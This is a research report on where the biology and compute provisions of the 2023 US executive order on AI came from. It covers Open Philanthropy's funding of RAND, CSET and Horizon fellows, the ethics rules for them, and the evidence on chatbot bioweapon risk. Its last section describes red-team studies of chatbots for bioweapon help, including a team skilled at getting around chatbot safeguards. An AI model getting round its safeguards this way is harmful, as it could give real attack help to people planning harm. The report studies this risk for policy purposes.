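| 1. Report large computing clusters to the government, secure them, and check who uses them for very large computations | 4.2(a)(ii): owners report clusters. 4.2(c) and (d): cloud companies report and identify foreign customers | Partial. Close on reporting, but the customer checks cover only foreigners | Executive Order 13984, for foreign cloud customers |
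| 2. Require developers to protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | 4.2(a)(i): developers report their protective measures. 4.2(b): threshold of 10²⁶ | Partial. Same number, but a duty to report protection and not to provide it | Company commitments on cybersecurity |
| 3. Have independent assessors review these models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | 4.1: federal guidance and tools for testing. 4.2(a)(i)(C): developers report their own results | Weak. No compulsory outside review and no power to delay a release | Company commitments on testing |
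| 4. Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | None | No match | Company commitments on sharing information |
| 5. Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to check their customers | 4.4(b)(i) and (iii): customer checks in the framework, backed by grant conditions | Partial. Same aim, but no general legal duty | Federal screening guidance of 2010; advice from a federal board |
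| 6. Require screening of DNA above a certain length, with a shared and regularly updated system | 4.4(b)(i) and (ii): standard methods and updated criteria for dangerous sequences | Partial. Same aim, but no length and no general legal duty | Federal screening guidance of 2010; advice from a federal board |

Cruz's "all six" is therefore too strong for Section 4. The clearest exception is the fourth recommendation, for a safe harbour. A safe harbour protects people from penalties when they admit a problem, so that others can learn from it. Section 4 made companies report to the government but offered them no such protection. Its new advisory board on AI safety and security would bring companies and officials together to advise a department, which is different from letting companies disclose their own failures without fear of punishment.

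The third recommendation is nearly as far from the order's text. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He wanted risk assessments before training, tests during it and a safety review before release, with the government able to hold back a model until its developer had solved the problems. Section 4 left both the testing and the decision to release with the company. The order therefore lacked the most demanding item on the list, which is evidence against the claim that RAND dictated it.

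The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is much better evidence for Cruz. Alstott offered it as a possible cut-off, several times larger than any AI system then in existence, and the order used the same number 41 days later. The match could be a coincidence, because anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing models might have chosen it. But officials could have chosen another round number or a measure other than computing power. The match suggests that Alstott and the drafters were drawing on the same discussion, and perhaps that he supplied the number.

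The thresholds for computing clusters, however, do not match. Alstott's example was a cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rough figure for the best chips of 2023, then 10,000 of them perform 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's threshold. The ratio depends on the kind of arithmetic counted, but the order was clearly more lenient.

The order's aims on DNA are very similar to Alstott's, but its legal force is different. Alstott wanted to require checks by every seller and suggested screening any fragment longer than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA's double strand. A low limit makes it harder to evade screening by ordering a dangerous gene in short pieces and joining them later. Section 4.4 sets no minimum length for screening, though the officials who wrote the framework were free to add one.

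Some of these differences probably reflect the limits of an executive order more than any rejection of Alstott's ideas. He was addressing senators, who can pass a law that binds every DNA maker in the country. A condition on grants may have been the closest lawful substitute available to a president. If RAND staff sent drafts to the White House, they presumably adapted them in the same way. The weak matches are therefore evidence against Cruz's statement about the testimony, but poor evidence that RAND had little influence.

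Alstott's six recommendations do not include four of the order's most distinctive biology provisions: the separate threshold for biological models, the grant condition, the National Academies study and the review of government data. RAND may have proposed these privately, but the public testimony gives no reason to think so, and the search for their origin has to start elsewhere.

### Screening was an old idea

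DNA screening has the longest history of any of the biology provisions. According to CSET, the Department of Health and Human Services published a voluntary screening framework in 2010 and updated it in 2023. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, had long called for compulsory checks on both sequences and customers. CSET said such recommendations dated back nearly two decades.

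The order directed the White House science office to incorporate existing government guidance into the screening framework where appropriate. *White House publishes framework for nucleic acid screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the result as building on the health department's 2023 guidelines, with rules on checking customers and sequences, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI and keeping records. Most of the content of the screening provisions therefore has a documented federal source and can be explained without reference to RAND.

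Open Philanthropy's records of giving begin in 2014, so it cannot have paid for the screening guidance that a federal department wrote in 2010. But CSET, which welcomed the screening requirement and is the source of much of this history, had received $100 million from Open Philanthropy, according to VentureBeat. That is a reason to be careful with CSET's opinion of the policy, though the dates of the federal guidance are easy to check.

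The order added the link to research grants, which gave weight to advice that makers had been free to ignore. The older guidance does not record who suggested this link or when. The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes a later Trump order as renewing the condition, so the idea outlasted the administration that adopted it and evidently appealed to officials beyond those friendly with RAND.

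### The companies' commitments of July 2023

The provisions on chatbots have a more recent source, the voluntary commitments made by seven AI companies in 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy organisation, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test their systems before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity. Two months later, Alstott's second, third and fourth recommendations covered the same subjects, so part of his testimony asked Congress to turn voluntary commitments into law.

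The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists biological, chemical and radiological risks first among the subjects to which the companies, in their voluntary commitments, promised to give significant attention in red-teaming. The fuller wording in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* refers to ways that systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model uses a very similar phrase about lowering the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons.

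The next item in the commitments covers systems that help with "vulnerability discovery" and exploitation, or finding and using weaknesses in software, and the definition's second example concerns the same two activities. Two consecutive items with much the same wording suggest that the drafters worked from the commitments or from notes behind them, although one shared phrase might be chance, particularly since talk of "barriers" was common in discussions of biological risk. Such borrowing would be unsurprising, because the White House had overseen both documents.

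On this evidence, the definition's biology clause more likely came from the commitments than from Alstott's testimony. The commitments do not explain the reporting duty's threshold of 10²⁶ operations or its lower threshold for biological models.

The commitments also came from interested parties. All seven signatories sold or developed AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had taken money from Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz. VentureBeat also reported that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A reader who doubts RAND's independence could reasonably doubt the signatories' independence too. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft hardly needed the foundation's help to reach the White House, and their participation shows that concern about biological risk extended beyond one donor's circle.

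### Who was warning the government about biology?

RAND raised the subject before the companies made their commitments in July 2023. According to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023), Matheny told lawmakers that April that using large models to develop "very capable biological weapons" was a grave risk, listing it with cyber weapons and disinformation. Officials preparing the commitments could have got the idea from him, directly or indirectly, but nothing in FCW's report connects his remarks to the commitments.

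At least one major AI company already had results from red-team tests on biological weapons when the order asked for them. Casagrande (2023) told senators in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models for biological risks since February 2023. Anthropic had approached it first. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic hired Gryphon for more than 150 hours of red-teaming on its chatbot.

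Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, also took his findings to the White House to tell officials how AI might teach people to make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him arriving with a dozen test tubes in a small black box. They held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

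The date of this visit matters because a briefing after October 2023 could not have influenced either the July commitments or the order. The evidence for the date is poor. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about three years later, places the visit in the spring of 2023. If that is right, the briefing came before the commitments and well before the order. Even then, a demonstration with a box of test tubes would better explain why officials took the danger seriously than why the order included any particular clause, such as the threshold of 10²³ operations.

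Casagrande was also not fully independent of the others in this dispute. Anthropic was a client, and Gryphon had worked with RAND on an experiment about whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. He disclosed both relationships in his written statement. Casagrande, Anthropic and RAND had worked together and shared some of their evidence, so their warnings should not count as three separate discoveries of the same danger.

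Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned the Senate on 25 July 2023 of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" for people planning large biological attacks, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. He wanted new models to pass demanding safety tests before release. This position was closer to Alstott's than the order was, even though the tests would have applied to his own company's models.

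By the summer of 2023, the White House could have heard about AI and biology from RAND, Anthropic, a firm that Anthropic had hired, and its own biosecurity advisers. Only the advisers had an obvious history of working on the subject before the recent concern about chatbots. The order would therefore probably have addressed biology even if RAND had said nothing, though it is much harder to say which of the clauses it would still have included.

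### What similarity, timing and access can prove

A similarity between two texts is good evidence of a connection when the shared feature is unusual. Experts had recommended checking DNA customers for years, so the presence of that recommendation in the order is almost no evidence of RAND's influence. The figure of 10²⁶ is more distinctive, but the match does not show who influenced whom. Officials may have adopted Alstott's number, he may have heard that they were considering it and endorsed it in public, or a third person may have suggested it to both.

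Alstott's earlier career makes it harder to establish who influenced whom. Besides holding White House posts, he had managed research for the intelligence community on subjects including AI and biosecurity, so some of the ideas he brought to the Senate may have originated in government. If former colleagues later put those ideas in the order, it would resemble his Senate proposals even if he had never sent anyone a draft.

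Timing can rule out a source more easily than it can confirm one. Nevo used timing to rule out a source for the rules on model weights, and the same reasoning applies to Alstott's testimony. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the July announcement also disclosed that an executive order was being developed. The testimony came two months later, so it cannot be why the order exists. It could still have affected the order's contents, and private advice may have begun long before the public hearing.

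Alstott had an unusually good opportunity to influence the order. It assigned the screening framework to the science office where he had worked, and the head of the National Security Council staff, where he had also worked, was to help coordinate the new grant conditions. But the companies had negotiated their commitments with the White House, and Casagrande had briefed officials there in person. Because they all had access, access alone doesn't show whose advice prevailed.

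Even the reported drafts, with dates and authors on them, would not show what the order would have said without RAND. Even if an early RAND draft contained the whole screening section, officials already had the health department's guidance and the advisory board's recommendations, and might have produced something similar on their own in another week or two. In that case, RAND would have saved them time without changing the policy much.

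A RAND draft containing the threshold of 10²³ operations would matter far more. There was no earlier federal guidance on the size of biological AI models, and the number does not appear in Alstott's testimony, so officials would have had less to draw on if nobody had proposed it. They might have chosen a different number, or applied the general threshold to every model and received no reports on protein models. The threshold's author is still unknown, but an outside adviser could have made more difference to this provision than to any other on biology.

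## How does a foundation's money reach people who advise the government, and what do the rules allow?

Open Philanthropy's money reached people who advise the US government through gifts to think tanks, through fellowships and, less directly, through temporary federal jobs. All three are legal. Conflict-of-interest rules are strictest for people who work inside a federal agency and looser for fellows in Congress. They place very few requirements on a think tank that advises the government from outside, as RAND did on the executive order.

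### Gifts to RAND

Senator Cruz counted $16 million in gifts from Open Philanthropy to RAND in 2023, and Politico's figure was similar. Neither total seems to include a further $14 million gift from Open Philanthropy that Jason Matheny, RAND's president, assigned to biosecurity. The table lists this gift with the April gift, as Open Philanthropy describes it, and the October gift, as it appears in Open Philanthropy's grants database.

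| Date | Amount | Who recommended it | Uses that Matheny chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Luke Muehlhauser, head of grants on AI governance | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| No date in the description | $14 million | Andrew Snyder-Beattie, head of biosecurity grants | Research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training for future specialists |
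| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Luke Muehlhauser | Technology policy training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies |

It is unclear when RAND received the biosecurity gift. In December 2023, DailyAI mentioned biosecurity as one purpose of the foundation's gifts, which suggests that RAND had received or been promised the money by then. If so, the total for 2023 was $30 million, nearly twice what the critics said. If the gift also came before the order, about two-thirds of the year's money did, compared with one-third when only the two AI gifts are counted.

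A larger gift for biosecurity is still poor evidence about who drafted the order's biology provisions. RAND's biology specialists are the people most likely to have spent it, and their director, Sella Nevo, denied having any direct role in the order.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND a further $2.5 million and $5 million in 2024, after Biden had signed the order. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* describes another $6 million, given after July 2024, for what is apparently the centre that Jeff Alstott directs. These gifts came too late to affect the drafting, but they show that the April gift began a continuing relationship.

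### How much control did the donor keep?

Open Philanthropy gave all this money "to be spent at the discretion" of Matheny, rather than tying the gifts to particular projects. A foundation can restrict a grant to a study it wants done, but Matheny could divide the October gift among several uses, including a centre for China studies that had no obvious connection with AI safety.

He probably had less freedom than this suggests. Each time, he chose uses that largely fitted the programme whose head had recommended the gift, so money from the AI programme went mostly to technology policy and money from the biosecurity programme went to biosecurity. Whatever the formal terms were, the two sides had presumably discussed the general subject beforehand.

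The foundation's most important decision was choosing Matheny. When it explained the April gift, it praised his earlier work at the intelligence community's research agency, at CSET and in the White House. The terms of the gifts are evidence that Open Philanthropy did not dictate clauses of the order through RAND, but it could still have strengthened the people at RAND who already agreed with the foundation.

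Matheny also had a reason to keep the foundation satisfied if he hoped for more gifts. But RAND had hundreds of other clients and donors, so it could have survived without the foundation's money.

CSET would have found that much harder. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its funding, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The individual grants come to slightly more:

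- $55 million over five years, to launch the centre in January 2019, according to Good Ventures.
- $8 million in January 2021, also according to Good Ventures.
- $38.9 million over three years in August 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

These grants add up to $101.9 million, which agrees with the more than $100 million that CSET announced. A news item on CSET's website gives the last grant as $42 million. The newspaper may have added this to the first grant of $55 million and missed the one in between, which would give exactly $97 million.

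A think tank with one main donor has several years of security after each grant, but may have to shrink or close if the donor loses interest. CSET would probably not have grown as large, or trained as many future officials, if Open Philanthropy had cared about something else. This dependence does not show that CSET's researchers changed their conclusions to please anyone.

### What Horizon's donors pay for

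A foundation can fund research through a gift to a think tank, or fund a fellowship that pays for a person's time in someone else's office. The Washington Examiner put Open Philanthropy's initial funding for the Horizon Institute for Public Service at $2.9 million. It also reported $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, an entry in an online database of grants, lists current pay of $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, with another $15,000 towards health care. In 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported placements of one or two years. The notice for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, on an effective altruism website, offers placements of six to twelve months.

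An office that takes a fellow on these terms can get a specialist without paying a specialist's salary. The office can decline the fellow or assign the person any work it likes, but the offer makes expertise in AI and biotechnology cheaper than expertise in, say, housing. A donor can therefore influence which subjects an office has time for without asking a fellow to take a position.

It is difficult to tell how much of Horizon's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, because tax filings don't identify people who give through donor-advised funds. These are accounts in which people set aside money for charity and then recommend where it should go, and the filings list only the organization that manages them. Using tax filings, Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The Good Ventures grant was about 39% of that total. The next largest sources were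 the National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $6.5 million, both of which manage donor-advised funds.

Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna give through both donor-advised funds and Good Ventures, so some of the $14 million from these two managers could be theirs, or possibly none. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it had many donors from across the political spectrum. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check who gave nearly half of the recorded money.

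### Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The current regulations, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, and guidance from the government's personnel office, in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, set out how a federal agency can borrow an outside employee:

1. The employer has to qualify. Accredited universities and federally funded research centres do. Another nonprofit has to satisfy an agency that one of its main functions is advice, research, education or similar work for governments, or for universities concerned with public management.
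2. The employee must have worked there for at least 90 days in a career position.
3. The agency, the employer and the employee sign an agreement that covers the duties, the pay and the conflict-of-interest laws. The agency does not need the personnel office's approval.
4. The agency and the employer decide who pays. The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost, although the guidance advises that whoever benefits most should pay the larger share.
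5. The employee works at the agency for up to two years, which it can extend by two more. A borrowed employee may lead a project but may not write federal workers' annual ratings or discipline them.
6. The employee goes back to the old job or a comparable one.

Professors on leave fit this procedure more easily than new fellows do. A new Horizon fellow has not worked there for 90 days, and Horizon would need an agency to certify it. The Washington Examiner reports that Horizon uses the Act but does not explain how it meets these conditions. Under the guidance, agencies also should not offer borrowed staff permanent jobs, because the programme is not meant to help people change careers. The newspaper reports that a Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department's export control office received an offer to continue in government. If he was there under the Act, a permanent offer from that office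 would have gone against the guidance.

Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House is the best-documented case. Documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny hired him while serving in the White House. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

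If the government reimbursed the full amount, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's White House work and Georgetown only ran the payroll, which makes the arrangement less alarming. Open Philanthropy's money mattered earlier, when it supported the centre where Buchanan worked and Matheny came to know him. Buchanan said that he had taken leave from his professorship and that President Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts.

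If a fellow's host agency reimbursed nothing, however, private money would pay for government work. Neither arrangement is secret by design, but the public can't easily find out about them. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the personnel office lacked complete and accurate data on how agencies used the programme.

### Whose interests count as a conflict?

Borrowed staff must obey most of the ethics laws that bind permanent officials, as Cusick (2006) explained to federal ethics officers in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* when he was director of the Office of Government Ethics. Borrowed staff may not take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their home institution. For instance, a professor on loan who supervised a research project for an agency could not choose his own university to carry it out.

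Agencies can waive this ban. A professor on full leave may also work on general policy that affects universities, as long as the policy does not specially benefit their own university.

Another criminal law forbids officials to take a private salary for government work. Cusick reported informal advice from the Justice Department that this law does not prohibit the arrangement, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act expressly lets the sending organisation pay the salary. The salary is therefore legal even if the government does not reimburse the organisation.

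The conflict-of-interest law covers the interests of an official's employer but not those of the employer's donors. Georgetown had no special financial interest in restricting chip exports, the policy for which Buchanan became known. Under this law, it would not matter that Open Philanthropy funded his centre, or that Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in an AI company. Buchanan's statement that he complied with every rule is therefore plausible, but it does not address the objection that the rules should also cover the sources of an employer's funding.

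Financial disclosure has a similar limit. A borrowed employee in a senior post that already requires a public financial report must file one. Someone whose duties were created for a particular assignment usually does not have to, though the agency may require a confidential report. Both reports cover the individual's finances, so they could show that an official owned shares in Anthropic, but not that a shareholder in Anthropic had funded the official's former research centre.

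### Fellows in Congress come under different rules

The regulations give little support to the Washington Examiner's claim that the Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress. Their definition of a federal agency includes some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but does not name congressional committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, so it could conceivably include them. But the House and the Senate have their own rules for fellows whose salaries are paid by outside organizations, and those rules would apply to a Horizon fellow in a senator's office.

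The House generally bans private money for official work. According to a letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a commission decided in the 1970s that corporations and other private parties should not pay for the House's official business. The House then made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests.

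A House fellow may not do work that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, keeps paying her while she works for another committee. That committee may accept her help, but she may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

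The example would clearly apply to a fellow paid by an AI company. Horizon, however, does not sell AI, and it is hard to see how it would gain financially from a law on AI safety. The ban also covers benefits to anyone else "affiliated" with the fellow. A strict reader might count a foundation that pays for most of a fellowship as affiliated, and through it a donor who owns shares in an AI company. A more natural reading is that the word refers to the fellow's own employers and organisations. The committee's examples do not include a sponsor's donor.

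Enforcement is weak. The House Ethics Committee acknowledges that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees, which includes fellows on outside salaries. It recommends that offices ask them to agree to behave properly.

The Senate requires more paperwork. Under Senate Rule 41 (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*), a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a fellow with outside pay stays longer than four weeks, the supervisor must report the source and amount of that pay when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) expressly includes people with fellowships from foundations.

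Fellows with high salaries also have to disclose their personal finances. The threshold in 2021 was $132,552, so a fellow on Horizon's current salary of $113,000 would not have reached it. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Code of Official Conduct* also requires committee staff who earn more than $25,000 and stay over 90 days to sell substantial holdings that the committee's decisions could directly affect, unless they get permission to keep them. A fellow who had come to a Senate committee from an AI company and still owned its shares would probably have to sell them, but the rule doesn't cover fellows in a senator's personal office.

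### Do older fellowships follow the rules?

This practice is older than Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) lists fellows as far back as 1973. It helps more than 30 partner organisations place scientists and engineers in government, and many of those partners choose and pay their own fellows. The American Political Science Association also sends people to Congress.

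The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that the Washington Examiner quoted criticising Horizon, looked at these programmes years before Politico's articles. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared public lists of fellows with the forms in the Senate's records office. Only 30% of the 230 AAAS placements in the Senate between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms on file, as did 26% of the 89 political science placements from 2010 to 2018. About one in seven of the reports that offices filed from 2016 to 2018 left out who was paying the fellow.

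POGO also found a fellow from the American Nuclear Society, which lobbies for nuclear technology, who had worked on a major energy bill. The society paid him $60,000 that year, lobbied on nuclear provisions that became part of the bill, and later endorsed it. POGO thought this appeared to violate the Senate's ban on work related to the interests of the company or industry providing the money. The society replied that it kept its fellows at arm's length and obeyed the ethics laws.

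This case is in one respect more troubling than anything in the published accounts of Horizon, because the sponsor was openly lobbying on the same bill. But Horizon shares a problem that POGO found elsewhere. Fellows state on a Senate form who pays them, but the sponsor does not have to name its own donors. One programme for Asian Pacific Americans received money from Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute, among others, while its fellows' forms named only the programme. A Horizon fellow could likewise fill in the form correctly by naming Horizon and omitting Open Philanthropy.

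The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) places its own fellows in Congress, so it does not object to the practice itself. It publishes each fellow's stipend and host office, and its fellows promise not to work on anything that benefits POGO. Nothing prevents other sponsors from doing the same. The House, which has no central record of who pays its fellows, could also adopt the Senate's reporting rule, as POGO recommended.

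### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Another donor, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had already faced a similar complaint over the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was later given the job of writing the order's DNA screening framework. Drawing on a Politico report, Winters (2022) writes in *Playing Both Sides*, an article for the privacy group EPIC, that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salary of a man who became the office's chief of staff, and had similar arrangements for other staff. The office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt.

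Schmidt had a more direct business interest in AI policy than Open Philanthropy did. He had invested in several AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which sold AI to the military. He also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that called for large increases in federal AI spending. EPIC had its own stake in the dispute, since it wanted the government to put civil rights first and had sued the commission for its records. But the court agreed with EPIC and ordered the commission to open its meetings and documents to the public.

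The comparison shows that private money near the White House's science staff was not unique to effective altruism. By law, a formal advisory commission has to meet in public, but a RAND researcher who answers an official's question by email ordinarily does not have to publish the answer.

### Financial and personal ties to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI was a donation, and neither the foundation nor the couple owns a stake in the company, according to Forbes India. Moskovitz did, however, invest in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million.

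In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple should no longer profit personally if the company does well, although their charitable work would still have more to spend. The transfer came more than a year after the executive order, so it does not remove the conflict that critics saw in 2023.

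Personal profit is still not a very convincing motive for the foundation's grants. Even at its 2025 value, the stake was worth less than a twentieth of Moskovitz's personal fortune, which Forbes India puts at $11 billion, and the couple have said they want to give away the vast majority of their money. Open Philanthropy had also launched CSET two years before the investment. But the couple could have favoured rules that suited Anthropic because they sincerely believed it was a safer developer than its rivals, and an ethics form that covers only financial gain would not reveal that.

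Matheny's tie to Anthropic was personal and not financial. In 2023, while RAND was advising on the order, he was both RAND's president and a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose part of the company's board. If he had been a federal official, ethics law would have counted the financial interests of any organisation he served as a trustee, and he might have needed a waiver to work on rules for Anthropic. Because he was outside the government, the law did not apply to him, and RAND could advise the White House on reporting duties for AI companies without his having to step aside.

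## How strong was the evidence of biological risk, and who paid for it?

The public evidence of biological risk from AI was weak when Biden signed the order in October 2023. Researchers had shown that chatbots would answer alarming questions about pandemics, but not that the answers helped an attacker more than an internet search would. Open Philanthropy had ties to much of this early research. It also funded RAND, which published a study three months after the order that found no measurable benefit to attackers.

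Later research suggests that chatbots in 2025 gave beginners modest help with laboratory work, though the estimates are uncertain. Separate evidence on biological design tools supports the order's provisions on DNA screening better than its reporting requirement for large models.

### The classroom exercise at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that experts also consider threatening, pointed to published laboratory methods and described gaps in the screening of DNA orders. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible"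 as soon as scientists had credibly identified them.

The exercise could not support such a strong conclusion. It had no control group working without chatbots, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, and nobody tested whether they could do any of the laboratory work.

Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a rigorous experiment and that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic. They thought the main obstacle was that scientists knew of few suitable viruses, and that the chatbots' limits mattered less. They recommended having outsiders test new models before release, removing dangerous papers from training data, and making DNA screening universal.

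Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, was more cautious that same month. He called it an open question whether chatbots taught people about dangerous biology better than search engines did. He thought they had the potential to, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about.

Some of the press was less careful. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) cited a Vox headline that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". They thought such headlines gave the impression that any malicious person could now obtain a sophisticated biological weapon.

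### The critique of November 2023

The best-known criticism of this research appeared within days of the order. In *Propaganda or Science*, a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The writer judged that the best evidence was a set of statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest relied on one experiment without a control group, apparently the MIT exercise. The writer concluded that the long list of citations gave "an illusion of evidence".

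Several people who worked on biological risk conceded much of this. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that included two of the MIT paper's authors, agreed that none of the cited papers showed that current chatbots increased the risk. SecureBio had released a second paper in October 2023, on whether future open models would give many people access to pandemic agents. That paper also had no control group, and one of its authors accepted that it did not establish a significant risk from existing models.

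Effective altruists also circulated the criticism. On 2 November, freedomandutility (2023) recommended the essay in a post on the movement's forum, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, and agreed that policy papers were making overconfident claims.

Other commenters thought that 1a3orn had attacked a claim nobody was making. The policy paper was about future models and stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing ones were already too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but pointed out that the paper described dangers that might be far off and then recommended steps for governments to take soon.

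The order's general reporting threshold lay above every existing AI system, so the duty was aimed at future models, and tests of GPT-4 could not show whether those would be dangerous. Weak evidence is a good argument against banning a technology but a much poorer one against asking companies for their test results, since officials who are unsure about a danger have good reason to want them. The reporting duty would also have met part of 1a3orn's complaint by giving the government data like Anthropic's, although the public still could not have checked it.

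The SecureBio employee also suggested that the public record is thin because specialists may have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic route by which a beginner could make a particular virus. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants new laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. This is a fair standard, and the early papers did not meet it. Researchers can usually include a control group without publishing dangerous details.

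### RAND's comparison with the internet

RAND compared teams with and without chatbots, which the MIT exercise had not done. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team used only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

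Eight experts then judged the plans. Four scored them from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, and four did the same for operational feasibility, which covers the practical side of an attack. The researchers combined the two averages into a viability score:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 3 on both scales gets a 3 overall. A plan that scores 5 and 1 has the same ordinary average, but it gets only about 2.2 because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

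The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to use. The chatbots produced some troubling text, but Mouton and colleagues found that it generally repeated what was already online.

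With so few teams, the exercise could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the scale. Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. An extra team, skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, scored highest, but mainly because its members carefully read academic papers. Their plan also did not go through the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

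The exercise did not closely test the order's main concern, which was the risk from non-experts. Most teams were supposed to include someone with relevant biological experience. Two extra teams had almost none, and they scored among the worst despite having chatbots, but there was no similar team without chatbots to compare them with. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result provides little evidence about models whose safeguards have been removed, which the order's definition was written to cover.

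Walsh (2024), also in the Bulletin, quoted RAND as concluding that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. That was too strong, because Mouton and colleagues wrote in the RAND report that their results could not disprove the risk and that they did not know how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

RAND did not have these results when it advised on the order. The report reproduces part of a chat from 22 September 2023, three days after Jeff Alstott testified to the Senate, so at least one team was still working when he made his recommendations. RAND's interim report in October found that AI could produce concerning text but left AI's effect on real attacks to future research, according to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. Alstott oversaw the group of projects that included the study, so he presumably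 knew the question was still unanswered.

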